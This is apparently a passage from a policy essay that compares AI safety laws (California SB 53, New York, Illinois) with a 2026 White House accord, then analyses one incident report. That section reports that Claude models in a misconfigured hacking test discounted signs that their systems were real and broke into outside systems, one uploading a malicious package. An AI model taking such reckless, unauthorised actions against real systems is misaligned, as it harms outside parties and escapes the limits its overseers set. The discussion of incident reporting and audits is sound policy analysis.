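SB 53 turns some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties: certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. The White House has taken a voluntary approach. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

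| | Status | What developers must do or have promised | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027 | Duties similar to California's | Every year from 2028 |
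| White House accord | Voluntary | Form a safety team, set internal standards, seek a board review | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

The state laws almost entirely regulate process. A Californian developer has to follow its framework, but it writes the framework and chooses the thresholds. It must publish and justify any major change, which makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly. The approach also encourages vague frameworks, because a company that promises less is less likely to break a promise. Fines are small. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The laws rely more on embarrassment and on how journalists, competitors and courts use the documents.

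Illinois's audits could correct some of this, because someone outside the company will check its work. Under the accord, companies would hire auditors much sooner, but the terms are far looser. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that it left room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The companies promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, a month after they hire the auditors, so the auditors may start with no agreed standard to check against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The commitment to board reviews is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to hold them,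 according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The report also concluded in February 2026 that SB 53 and similar laws were too new to tell whether they reduced risk.

Several of these provisions make sense even to someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. The rival camps in the previous section agreed on disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection. Incident reports also let companies learn from one another's mistakes, and a published framework lets customers and investors compare companies. Annual audits cost more, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a lenient one.

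Catastrophic risk assessments are less useful to a sceptic, but they cost a few large companies little enough that a small chance of catastrophe justifies them. None of the measures in the table requires a halt to development.

### What one incident report could settle

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos 5 model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a hacking test. This was one of four cases, published between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no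 attempt at concealment.

The disclosure established that a faulty test set-up was enough to let a leading model attack real systems by accident. Other companies could check their own tests for the same fault, and regulators could require better isolation, whatever their views on superhuman AI. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, so the problem wasn't limited to Anthropic.

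But the report couldn't settle what the behaviour meant. A sceptic who accepts Anthropic's facts can say that the model did what its testers asked, that they had told it this was a simulation, and that the people who misconfigured the test were at fault. Someone worried about alignment can accept the same facts and answer that the model carried on despite evidence that the systems were real, and that a more capable one might do far more damage in the same way. Anthropic also investigated its own product, and an outsider would need the full logs to check its conclusion that the models hid nothing.

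Researchers also cannot tell from four cases how often this happens. Biosafety researchers could estimate an infection rate from American records because they knew how many laboratories had operated and for how long. To estimate a comparable rate for AI, researchers would need to know how many tests the companies had run and how many of those accidentally had internet access.

California Legislature's *SB 53* might not even have required Anthropic to report the incident. Under the law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception counts only if the model uses it to get round its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A malicious package from a model would probably meet neither definition if it injured nobody and the model concealed nothing. Legislators who want early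 warnings would need to cover near misses like this one and collect the number of tests as well as failures.
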